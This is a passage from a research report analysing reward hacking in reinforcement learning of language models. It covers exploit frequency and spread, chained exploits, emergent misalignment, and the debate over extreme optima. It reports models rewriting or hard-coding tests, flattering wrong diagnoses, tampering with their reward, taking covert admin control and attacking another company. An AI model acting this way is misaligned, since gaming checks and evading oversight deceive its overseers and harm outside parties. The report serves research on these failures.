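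The accidental exploits also caused an indirect method to underestimate low exploit rates. EleutherAI gave the model the opening words of reasoning that led toward cheating, measured how often it went on to cheat, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that opening unprompted. At the first four checkpoints, the estimates were between about 300 and 100,000 times too low, because the openings led toward deliberate cheating while most actual exploits had begun with innocent reasoning. So a very low estimate of an exploit's starting probability may only mean that the researchers tested the wrong kind of reasoning.

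### Exploits that need no rare discovery

Two other tasks in Wong and colleagues' work show that an exploit's starting frequency matters less when the reward rises gradually. In one, Qwen3-4B wrote short biographies. A program extracted the factual claims and gave points for accuracy, writing quality and the number of claims, with the last weighted double. Each additional claim up to 15 therefore added 2/15, or about 0.13 points, and raised the total unless the points for accuracy and quality fell by more than that. The average score for the number of claims rose from 0.30 to 0.96 out of 1, which corresponds to going from about 4 or 5 claims to more than 14. The average share of claims that the reference text supported fell from 23 to 11 percent.

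The policy's ordinary answers already differed in length and detail, and training could favor the ones with slightly more claims at each step, so the policy never had to produce an answer with 14 doubtful claims by chance. This report labels the exploit "chained", and each step was close to what the policy was already doing.

In the other task, the model answered patients who had suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5. Qwen3-4B sometimes agreed with wrong suggestions before training and did so more often afterward. This near exploit scored lower than the intended behavior, but agreeing was probably easier to learn than medicine.

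### What frequency has been enough

Prime Intellect measured how the wait depends on a word's starting frequency. In experiments separate from those with "silver", it asked the same model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word in each run. Each training step used 128 stories.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Expected number per step at the start | Steps until half of stories contained it |
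|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 (48% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

The wait grew much more slowly than 1/p. "Forgotten" started out five times as common as "Midnight", but its wait was only seven steps shorter. This looks more like the logarithmic growth calculated for the natural gradient. Prime Intellect's learning rate was also 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues, so a few rewarded samples could move the policy much farther. Onset thus depends on more than the starting frequency. *SimHack* (2026) also found that the same starting policy can begin to hack at very different times under different training recipes.

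Prime Intellect concluded from these results that no level of rarity is safe and that rare hacks are only slower, but the experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, which would mean "Tuesday" appeared in one story. If the sample was 640 stories, the true frequency of "Tuesday" could have been anywhere from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115. The experiment also didn't include a word that the model had not produced before training.

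In an earlier version of Wong and colleagues' coding environment, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its answers before training. With 256 answers per step, that is about one attempt every four steps. Hacking still took hold after about 80 to 100 steps, though at the starting rate the model would have made only about 20 attempts by then.

The table compares the cases with a measured starting frequency.

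| Exploit | Starting frequency | Answers per step | Expected number per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 14 judge-fooling patterns, not planted | About 1 in 9,200 | 256 | 0.03 | None in 300 steps |
| Replacing the coding tests | About 1 in 1,100, including failed attempts | 256 | 0.2 | Took hold in 80 to 100 steps |
| "Tuesday" in a forest story | About 1 in 640, very uncertain | 128 | 0.2 | Nearly half of stories at step 100 |
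| First exploit in the two-pattern runs | 1 in 71 to 1 in 39 | 256 | 4 to 7 | Took off in 40 to 60 steps |

In runs that drew between about 10,000 and 80,000 answers, a starting frequency near one in a thousand has been enough for training to find and spread an exploit, while one in ten thousand has not. This threshold should fall as the number of samples grows. At a frequency of 1 in 9,200, a run of ten million answers would include about 1,100 exploits, more than were needed before any exploit became common quickly in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. However, nobody has shown that rewards spread this thinly would have the same effect.

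Exploits that appeared in the samples did not always spread. The unplanted judge-fooling patterns appeared five times in one run and did not become more common. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) tested a harmless task in which a model had to press colored buttons in a secret order. When the model started with a 60 percent success rate, GRPO raised it to 100 percent within eight updates. When the experimenters changed the order to one that did not occur in groups of 256 attempts, no attempt earned a reward and the success rate stayed at zero.

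The successful exploits in the table were all near the policy's ordinary behavior. Researchers had reason to choose them, because a loophole that training can't find within the available compute is of little use in an experiment. None of these experiments measured what happens to an exploit that the model initially produces one time in a million.

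## How a rare exploit spreads and leads to further ones

Once training has rewarded an exploit on some problems, it can spread to others. The change in the policy could also make reachable a different exploit that the starting policy would almost never have produced. A long series of new exploits could move the policy far from its ordinary behavior, while the spread of a single near exploit could not. An experiment demonstrates a link in such a series only if it shows that rewarding the first exploit made the second more likely before the second had earned any reward. The judge-fooling patterns that overtook one another in Lyu and colleagues' runs don't meet this test, because fine-tuning had planted all of them in the policy before the runs began.

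### How an exploit on one problem reaches others

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva report 325 training runs on medium and hard programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 runs, a model could replace the function that tested its answer, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments. In the other 20, an answer earned full reward if it passed the examples printed in the problem, so the model could hard-code the results for those examples instead of solving the problem. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole. They count failed attempts to replace the test function as exploits, so in those runs onset can come before half of the answers cheat successfully.

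A starting policy that exploited the loophole more often sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one that exploited it less. Even with the same starting policy, the time to onset depended on the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate. It also varied when Deng and colleagues repeated a run with identical settings.

One likely reason is that a single starting rate combines behaviors that differ greatly in how likely they are to spread. In the runs with printed examples, many of the early answers that passed only the examples were ordinary faulty programs. Clear hard-coding was much rarer, but it eventually became dominant. A faulty program passes by luck on a particular problem, whereas hard-coding can work on almost any problem, so a reward for hard-coding probably carries over to more problems.

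Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts onset from effects of this kind. For every problem, it stores the probability that the policy will answer correctly, exploit the loophole or do something else. Samples from the starting policy supply the initial values. The simulator then repeats these steps:

1. Draw answers to the problems scheduled for this training step, using the stored probabilities.
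2. Give each answer an advantage, calculated as in GRPO.
3. Use the advantages to update the stored probabilities for all problems, including those not scheduled for this step.

The update acts on the logarithm of the odds. Let x be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of an exploit on one problem, compared with an answer in the "something else" group. It starts at 0. Apart from a smoothing term, the rule is

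new x = x + step size × (A × x + b)

Both A and b depend on the answers just drawn. A strengthens or weakens a shift that has already happened, while b can start a shift on a problem where x is still 0. The simulator calculates them from numbers for how strongly an exploit on each problem affects the others and how strongly each problem responds. It fits these numbers to records of real runs.

Suppose the starting policy exploits the loophole in 0.1 percent of its answers to a problem. A group of 16 answers then has a 1.6 percent chance of including an exploit. If rewarded exploits on other problems raise x to 3 and nothing else changes, the odds of an exploit grow by a factor of e^3, or about 20. The exploit then appears in 2 percent of answers, and a group of 16 has a 27 percent chance of including one. Training can soon reward the exploit on this problem too, even if the policy had never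 produced it there. The perfect walk became more likely in the same way, through parameters it shared with rewarded behavior.

After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset for eight training setups with the larger one. The average error was 11 percent, compared with 24 percent for estimates based on five real runs of each setup. Both methods had zero error on the setup with the lowest learning rate, probably because none of its runs reached onset and all were counted as ending at the final step. Without that setup, the errors are 13 and 27 percent. This is good evidence that the simulator captures how exploits spread, although a comparison with a version that treats each problem separately would show how much the links between problems contribute.

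Problem order had a large effect on when exploitation began. It began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. They then used the simulator to choose four orders that should delay exploitation. In real runs, exploitation began 97 percent later on average under these orders than under four ordinary orders of the same problems.

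Drawing more answers per problem led to onset in fewer steps, because a larger group is more likely to include a rare exploit. The exploit didn't necessarily take over after fewer answers, though, since a step with 64 answers per problem uses four times as many as a step with 16.

### Whether a failed exploit prepares a successful one

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, describe what looks like a chain of different exploits within single runs. They trained Phi-4-mini, with 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 3B on programming problems and let both models rewrite the tests, without prompting them to do so. Training went through the same three phases with all five random seeds for each model:

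- In roughly the first 10 steps, many answers rewrote the tests but still failed, because the new tests contained checks that the model's own program couldn't pass.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
- After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, but now with versions that accepted any program.

Wu and Tang suggest that honest practice taught the models more about what would pass, which prepared them to cheat successfully. One of their experiments counts against this. They limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, which shortened the honest phase and made successful cheating start earlier. If the models had needed honest practice to find the exploit, shortening that practice should have delayed it.

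Honest answers seem to have competed with the exploit. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions and never returned to cheating. Llama solved fewer of them and did return to cheating. A few answers may have contained tests that accept any program from the beginning. Training would then have suppressed the common rewrites that failed while the rare successful ones slowly spread. In that case, the final exploit was close to the policy's ordinary behavior from the start. Counting such answers in the first ten steps would show whether this is right.

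### What a model learns about its scorer

Training could also make an exploit reachable by teaching the policy something that is not itself an exploit. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for such learning in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter programming model. They trained it on contest problems with an incomplete set of tests that a program could fool in three known ways. The proxy reward was the share of these tests that the program passed. A complete set of tests, not used in training, measured true performance.

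Beigi and colleagues showed the model the same problems and finished programs at successive checkpoints. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the program would pass a limited test, and whether there was a specific way it could pass the test without solving the task. Two other language models scored the replies for clarity and detail. Beigi and colleagues also identified patterns in the model's internal activations that correlated with high scores, and tracked those patterns during training.

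| What passed its threshold | Step, from the model's replies | Step, from its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting whether the test will accept it | 47 | 43 |
| Explaining how it exploits the test | 103 | 96 |

Exploits did not reach a quarter of the model's answers in two consecutive evaluations until about step 164. Performance on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent, while performance on the incomplete tests rose to 86 percent. Along the way, programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones became more common. Since the reward gave partial credit, these programs could have been intermediate steps between honest solutions and exploits.

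The table does not show that the model could explain an exploit before it first produced one. In one example, the model submitted an exploit at step 40 and described it as a correct solution. By step 140 it was submitting the same kind of exploit while noting that it didn't solve the problem. When commenting on a fixed set of exploits, the model treated 82 percent of them as correct at step 40 but only 14 percent at step 200. In EleutherAI's checkpoints, the model also seemed to recognize its accidental early exploits only after first using them.

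The questions also gave the model some help by mentioning that a test might be incomplete. A high score therefore shows that the model can explain a loophole when asked, but not that it uses this knowledge when it writes a program. In a comparison of models of different sizes and families, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest final score, 0.82, but exploited the tests less often than the other instruction-tuned models.

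Beigi and colleagues combined the three scores into one number, the share of known exploits for which the model gave a clear and specific reply to all three questions. They used it to forecast exploitation at 200 checkpoints from before the sustained onset. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5 percent of current answers were exploits, the exploit rate 20 steps later was 5 percent for those with low scores, 18 percent for middle scores and 37 percent for high scores.

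The score therefore contains information that the current exploit rate does not. But checkpoints with high scores probably came later in training, when onset was closer anyway. Comparing these forecasts with forecasts based on the step number alone would show how much the questions improve the predictions.

In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when roughly 40 percent of its answers were exploits, and continued training with two of the three loopholes closed. Within 60 steps, the model was using the remaining loophole in 49 to 61 percent of its answers, depending on which one stayed open. Its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before it began using the exploit more often.

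This would be strong evidence of a chain if the copied model had almost never used the remaining loophole before training. If it already used the loophole in a few percent of answers, training only had to reinforce an exploit close to the model's ordinary behavior.

In another branch, Beigi and colleagues trained the copied model on the complete tests for 80 steps. Exploits fell to 3 percent of answers, but the model could still explain them as well as before. When they restored the incomplete tests, sustained exploitation returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 from the original start. They link this quick return to the information the model had retained about the scorer. However, the remaining exploits may be enough to explain it, because 3 percent is a high starting frequency. Wong and colleagues' model started with exploits in about one attempt in a thousand and needed only 80 to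 100 steps.

Removing the three activation patterns from the trained model lowered its exploit rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed its accuracy on programming problems without the flawed tests, which suggests that the patterns contribute to the exploits. Showing that they made the exploits reachable in the first place would require suppressing them from the start of training and seeing whether the exploits still appeared.

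### Where the first exploit came from

Researchers studying what follows an exploit often supply the first exploit themselves. This saves computing time, but their experiments then can't show whether the model would have found that exploit unaided.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on staged tasks with increasingly serious exploits. Wu and Tang cite the study as evidence that exploit strategies can carry over to new prompts and evaluations. The staging makes it a direct test of whether one exploit can prepare a model for the next. But the experimenters chose the stages and their order, and ordinary training might never present such a sequence.

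In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about the exploits, either by describing them in the prompt or by first training the models on synthetic documents about them. After reinforcement learning had made the exploits common in coding tasks, the models also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by committing sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting its Claude models to find the exploits without such documents or prompts. The exploits may therefore have been too rare in those models' behavior to come up during training.

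In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models (Olmo 7B and 32B, and GPT-OSS 20B and 120B). When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four learned to exploit the tests under most settings.

The documents had a less uniform effect. Golechha and colleagues trained each model on about 70,000 of them. The models then named the specific exploits in 25 to 30 percent of their answers to general questions, up from 0 to 7 percent. With no descriptions in the prompt, they used the exploits very rarely, but the original models had never used them. Reinforcement learning made this use more frequent in both Olmo models, after the experimenters enlarged the groups of answers and made other changes to encourage exploration. Neither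 GPT-OSS model learned to exploit the tests this way. Teaching a model about an exploit can therefore lead the model to try it, but the model must do so often enough for training to reward it.

The broader misbehavior was weaker and less consistent than Anthropic had reported. After reinforcement learning, the Olmo models trained on the documents scored between 6 and 13 percent on Golechha and colleagues' overall measure of misbehavior. Most of this came from an evaluation called Frame Colleague, where one run reached 65 percent. Some of the misbehavior also appeared before the exploits. In the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS model, training on the documents significantly increased misbehavior before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this effect.

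Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 without the documents, on a varied set of coding tasks with loopholes. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily, though a staged order of tasks helped them explore. GPT-OSS 120b had failed to learn exploits in Golechha and colleagues' runs, which did use documents. Whether an exploit is near therefore depends on the tasks and the training method as well as on the model.

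These experiments also give some of the best evidence that one exploit can lead to another. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained models tried to exploit the scorer much more often than the untrained ones, and sometimes used methods that Yudelson and Ivanov had not expected. One task was designed to tempt an agent to take more processors than it was allowed, but the agent mainly did the long calculations before the timer started, though it had never been rewarded for doing so on that task.

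But the effect was limited. The models often stopped after trying the first exploit that came up in their reasoning, and they missed loopholes that Yudelson and Ivanov considered obvious. Both models also scored near zero on almost all tests of broader misbehavior. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a collection of transferable tricks rather than a general drive to obtain reward.

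Other studies found similar carry-over:

- Khalifa and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on number puzzles also cheated on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In the puzzles, the models changed the target or the test. In the programming problems, the experimenters looked for answers copied from visible tests or otherwise hard-coded, so the cheating had changed its form.
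- EleutherAI found that fine-tuning on examples of exploits mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look. A few types, such as replacing real functionality with a mock version, appeared only after fine-tuning.
- *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models to exploit coding tasks in which they had tools. They then exploited tasks without tools as well, which they had rarely done before.

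Reinforcement learning on code in general may cause part of this carry-over. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, training on coding tasks that nobody had deliberately made exploitable raised one model's exploit rate on a separate test from 23 to 30 percent. Comparing trained and untrained models can't separate this effect from the effect of rewarded exploits.

Unlike a new exploit, broader misbehavior can arise even if the reward doesn't favor it. Deng and colleagues cite *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, for the possibility that exploits learned in training lead to harmful actions after deployment. Such actions can be serious even if they receive no reward, but in that case they are side effects of shared parameters and don't bring the policy closer to the maximum of its objective.

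### Changes within a single session

A model can also move from ordinary behavior to an exploit without further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory that carried over between games and access to a hidden copy of the solution. They often needed several games to find the copy. After using it once, they almost always repeated the exploit, which the memory made easier.

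In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents were looking for a general way to get passing scores on them. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. This may have been a chained exploit with a distant outcome, since the agents went from failing tasks to working together on the scorer, and then to attacking another company's systems.

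But these steps were parts of a plan. METR's account doesn't show that training had rewarded each of them, and METR did not investigate earlier incidents in training. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents were trying to get around, so they would not have needed the attack to get a passing score. An agent can therefore take an extreme action because it is mistaken about the objective, as well as because the action actually maximizes it.

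### Which results show a chain

The table sorts the main results by whether they show one exploit spreading or a link to a different one.

| Study | How the first exploit arose | What followed | What this is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SimHack* | The model's own samples | The same exploit on more problems | Spread |
| Wu and Tang | The model's own samples | A more successful way to rewrite tests | Replacement, perhaps by an exploit present from the start |
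| Beigi and colleagues | The model's own samples | A shift to the loophole left open | A possible link |
| Denison and colleagues | Staged tasks | Strategies that carried over to other settings | A link, along a path that the experimenters built |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Examples or the model's own samples | A different form of cheating on new tasks | A probable link |
| Golechha and colleagues | Prompts or documents | Misbehavior in some unrelated tests | A side effect |
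| Yudelson and Ivanov | The model's own samples, with a staged order of tasks | Some new exploits in unfamiliar tasks | A probable link |
| METR | Agents' plans during a test | An attack on another company | A chain of plans, with an unknown contribution from training |

A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the first loophole open for one copy and closed for the other. Experimenters would then count how often each copy produced a second exploit before receiving any reward for that exploit. A higher count for the copy that had learned the first exploit would establish a link. Repeating the test from each new exploit would show how far a series of such links can move a policy from its ordinary behavior. Each probable link in the table is between two ways of fooling a coding test, and none of these studies followed a series of links to a behavior as remote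 from the task as Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces.

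## What the record implies for the claim about extreme optima

The catalogues and experiments invite two opposite conclusions about edge instantiation, Yudkowsky's hypothesis that the maximum of most objectives is a weird extreme. The argument from exploits takes them as confirmation:

1. Trained agents have repeatedly scored well on objectives in ways their designers did not intend.
2. These exploits were the highest-scoring behaviors that the objectives allowed, or close to it.
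3. Training found them because it searches for whatever scores highest.
4. Under most objectives that people can state, the highest-scoring behavior is extreme.
5. Training a capable enough system on such an objective will therefore produce extreme behavior.

The argument from nearness takes them as a reason to worry less:

1. Where researchers know how training reached an exploit, the exploit lay near the agent's ordinary behavior or at the end of a series of small rewarded steps.
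2. Training therefore strengthens what a policy already does and does not search for maxima.
3. A policy that changes in this way will have only limited effects on the world.
4. Developers will keep using the same kind of training.
5. The worry about extreme optima therefore does not carry over to trained systems.

Several writers defend steps of these arguments, but none of those discussed here makes either argument in full.

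### What each side has written

Yudkowsky's case does not depend on observed exploits. Yudkowsky, in *Unforeseen maximum*, traces the danger to options that a programmer overlooks. The programmer considers some options, sees that option x gets the highest score among them, and also thinks x is good. But the AI has another option, y, for which

score(y) > score(x), while value(y) is much lower than value(x)

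where value is the programmer's own standard. In 2009, for example, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed scoring an AI by how much better it becomes at compressing what it senses. He expected such an AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that it could score higher by building a device that encrypts a long, regular string of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. The string looks random until the key arrives, and then the AI can compress it to almost nothing.

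For this to be a problem, the AI must be able to carry out y. The distance of exploits from ordinary behavior is relevant only to the separate question of whether training would ever produce a policy that does so. Yudkowsky also describes a "context disaster", in which a system behaves well during development because y is not yet among its options, then chooses y after it becomes more capable. Because he expects this, harmless exploits by weak agents are little evidence against his hypothesis, though they do little to support it either.

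The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey of recent exploits, in September 2026. Rogero writes that simple algorithms found their early exploits "more or less by accident" and that training then reinforced them. He reports that more capable models use more sophisticated exploits and often look for another when developers block one. He does not argue that any of these exploits was the maximum of its objective, so his survey supports the first step of the argument from exploits but not the second.

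The best-known case against the third step is AI researcher Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner gives the example of a person who presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. The agent may later learn that the button causes the reward, but training has not strengthened any tendency to seize the button, so the agent has no particular reason to do so.

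He also considers theorems that guarantee an algorithm will reach the best policy. If these theorems applied to people, he argues, anyone who would find a drug extremely rewarding would end up crossing the world to take it. The theorems assume that the learner tries everything, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He responds to the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

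In a later post about language models that game their tests, TurnTrout separates two meanings of reward hacking. A reward optimizer reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A model that hard-codes test answers is completing its task in an unintended way, and he says his earlier essay was never about the second kind. So it would be a mistake to cite the essay as predicting that exploits would be rare or mild.

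Quintin Pope, whom TurnTrout credits with helping to develop these ideas, has applied similar reasoning to the molecular smiley faces. He considers Yudkowsky's prediction a substantial but false claim about where reinforcement learning ends up. He thinks the result depends on which rewards the agent actually receives and what it is thinking when it receives them. He still doubts that Hibbard's proposal to reward an AI for human smiles would have worked.

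*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), also by Pope and Nora Belrose, rejects the argument that because there are more possible schemers (AIs that hide their real aims) than non-schemers, AIs are likely to become schemers. A similar caution applies to exploits, since the number of possible extreme policies does not determine how likely training is to reach one. Elsewhere, Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent, according to *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, a critical reply. That figure covers AI risk as a whole, so we can't treat it as an estimate about exploits.

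TurnTrout and Yudkowsky both expect a true maximizer to find bad extremes, but they disagree about whether training produces anything like one. TurnTrout thinks that an agent built to choose the highest-graded of all possible plans would look for plans that fool the grader, and he calls such designs doomed. He regards this as a problem with those designs, not with alignment in general.

Their critics have focused on the same point. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, notes that the pseudonymous writer gwern had argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms. One respondent accepts TurnTrout's claim for some systems but not for the capable ones that people should worry about, and argues that those will predict the results of their actions and use the predictions to plan. TurnTrout had limited his essay to model-free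 policy gradients, which adjust a policy from scored samples without such planning. He suggested in a note that the key factor is probably how much of a system's computation goes into search while it runs.

### Why an exploit is weak evidence of a maximum

Many of the older exploits were probably not the highest-scoring behaviors available. The flipped brick and the accidental radio, for example, probably scored below the intended behavior.

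Language-model exploits more often reach the top score because many tasks are pass or fail, but the intended behavior reaches it too. Rogero describes an audit by the software company Cursor, in which a language model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of programming problems. The reviewing model judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Both methods earn the same score, so Claude's choice shows which was easier or more familiar, not that training had pushed it toward an extreme.

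In Yudkowsky's cauldron example with a capped score, building helpers raises the expected score by only 0.0009. A planner that compares expected scores will choose the helpers however small the gap is. Ordinary gradient training responds to the size of the gap. By the two-option formula derived earlier, a policy that builds helpers in 1 percent of its attempts would need about

1 / (2 × 0.0009 × 0.01) = 56,000 time units

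before building helpers became its usual behavior, compared with 50 if helpers raised the expected score by 1. Sampling would slow it further. When success is already 99.9 percent likely, all the answers in a group of 16 succeed 98.4 percent of the time. GRPO learns nothing from those groups.

This calculation leaves out tasks where the score has no cap or where ordinary behavior often fails. Training on those tasks can favor an exploit much more strongly. The calculation also assumes that nothing else favors the helpers, such as shared parameters that training strengthens on other tasks. But it shows why training on an objective can be very unlikely to produce an extreme plan, even if that plan is the objective's exact maximum.

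An exploit also does not prove that the policy was looking for one. TurnTrout points out that evolution selected people for having descendants without making them value that above everything else. The early exploits in EleutherAI's checkpoints of GPT-OSS-20b mostly looked like lucky mistakes, and an evolved circuit cannot plan.

More recent models sometimes plan their exploits. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of exploit attempts came with written reasoning that explicitly justified the exploit. TurnTrout cautions that even when a model mentions getting more reward, it may mean only that it wants to do well, be imitating stories about AI, want reward as a means to something else, or value reward for itself.

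These possibilities matter more for predicting what a model will do when reward conflicts with its other aims than for judging how far an exploit can lie from ordinary behavior. A model that compares several plans by how likely they are to pass a test can choose an unusual one, regardless of why it compares them that way. Written reasoning about the grader therefore supports the argument from exploits better than any score does, although none of these studies shows that models compare enough plans to approach a maximum.

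### Why nearness is limited comfort

No distant exploits have been confirmed, partly because the experiments sampled so little. The language-model runs with measured starting frequencies drew at most about 80,000 answers each. An exploit that appears once in a million answers would show up in only 8 percent of runs of that length. The research organization FAR AI notes in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the likelihood of an exploit depends on a system's ability, including its computing resources for developing one. Most of the agents in the catalogues had little ability and few computing resources.

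A model's capability also affects which exploits are close to its ordinary behavior. A model that is more reliable at each step produces long sequences far more often, as in the earlier example of 20-step solutions, so its ordinary behavior can include a sophisticated exploit that a weaker model would almost never produce. This difference can arise under the same kind of training, without either model having to search for a maximum.

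Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, can do something similar for reasoning about reward. TurnTrout originally argued that an agent would not know about reward early in training, so training could not reinforce thoughts about it. He has since withdrawn this argument for language models, because they already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models have read that smart AIs seek reward and may imitate that behavior. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward optimization.

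As evidence, he cites Denison and colleagues' staged tasks, where by his count Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,100. The low rate supports his claim that the model had not become a reward optimizer, but it is not low enough to be reassuring as a starting frequency. At that rate, training with 256 answers per step would produce such a modification about once every 16 steps, and exploits that started out only about four times as common have taken over in 80 to 100 steps.

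A starting policy may also have gone through earlier training that rewarded exploits. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of a set of software tasks in about 80 percent of its attempts. Exploits of this type are ordinary behavior for that model. In a METR test from 2025, a model gamed 80 percent of its attempts with the original prompt and still gamed 70 percent when the prompt asked it not to reward hack. If developers start the next run from such a model, staying near the starting policy no longer means staying near what the designers intended.

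One series of changes has already continued across several models. OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. ChatGPT learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained later models on some of those answers, and the later models mentioned the creatures too. The result was harmless, and mentioning a goblin is close to ordinary writing, but measuring any single training run would have missed part of the total change.

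Rogero also describes a much more serious sequence of events that ended in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. For over two months, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system, at first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. The company removed the access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days the models were communicating through the same system in a new way, and soon after, they reached the internet and began the attacks.

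Rogero concludes that training reinforced cooperation in finding exploits. This is the most plausible known example of a chain that ended far from ordinary behavior, since each stage could have helped the models pass more tests. But he doesn't report how much reward the models earned at each stage, or whether models without access to the internal system would have attacked anyway. OpenAI's training records could settle this if they include scores from before and after the models began passing messages.

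Small changes to a policy can have large effects even without a chain. The walker who leaned slightly to the right fell off the cliff a hundred times as often. The gap between behavior and outcome is even wider for a policy that plans. Suppose a model ordinarily tries one approach after another until a test passes. In a closed environment, it might hard-code an answer. With an internet connection and a stolen password, the same unchanged policy might attack another company, which is an extreme outcome at a distance of zero nats from the starting policy.

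Pope argues that people acquire a taste for ice cream only by eating it and finding it rewarding. He suggests that AI designers should likewise avoid rewarding bad actions, though he adds that this isn't easy. This remedy would stop training from directly reinforcing an exploit, provided designers recognize the exploit whenever it occurs. It would protect less against behavior that becomes more likely because it shares parameters with behavior designers were right to reward, and not at all against a plan the policy first forms after training.

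### How the published cases mislead

Whether people notice, publish and explain an exploit depends partly on how far it lies from ordinary behavior. The biases run in both directions:

- Striking cases get attention. A boat on fire makes a better video than a chatbot that adds one unnecessary paragraph, so collections exaggerate how strange exploits usually are.
- Experimenters seldom publish failed searches. When a simulator contains a bug and training never finds it, usually nobody knows that there was anything to report. This makes training look better at finding exploits than it is.
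- Researchers who study reward hacking choose loopholes that their models can find within a short run. Their results therefore overstate the proportion of exploits that are near.
- Developers often intervene once they see an exploit. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update after three days, for example. Chains may look short because people keep cutting them off.
- An exploit that looks like success can escape notice. If a reviewer can't tell a false answer from a true one, the answer enters the records as a correct solution.

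Missing histories add another bias, because isolation is harder to establish than nearness. An isolated exploit is therefore much more likely than a nearby one to be labeled "cannot be told".

Suppose, for illustration, that training has produced 1,000 exploits, 900 near and 100 isolated. People publish 2 percent of the near ones, which is 18, and 30 percent of the isolated ones, which is 30. A reader of the catalogue would conclude that 63 percent of exploits are isolated. Now suppose that the published details are enough to classify half of the near cases and a tenth of the isolated ones. That leaves 9 near and 3 isolated, so a reader who counts only the classified cases would conclude that 25 percent are isolated, when the true figure is 10 percent.

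Of the 19 older cases in this report's tables for games, simulated bodies and artificial evolution, 11 were probably near or chained and the other 8 could not be classified. Even if all the labels are right, anywhere from 0 to 42 percent of the 19 could be isolated exploits. The 19 are not a random sample, so that range does not apply to exploits in general.

### Where the predictions differ

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, criticizes Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for offering no theory that data could refute. The criticism has some force against edge instantiation as well. If an extreme exploit appears, it confirms the hypothesis, and if none appears, the agents may not have been advanced enough. The argument from nearness has the same weakness when its defenders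 can call any exploit "near" after training has found it.

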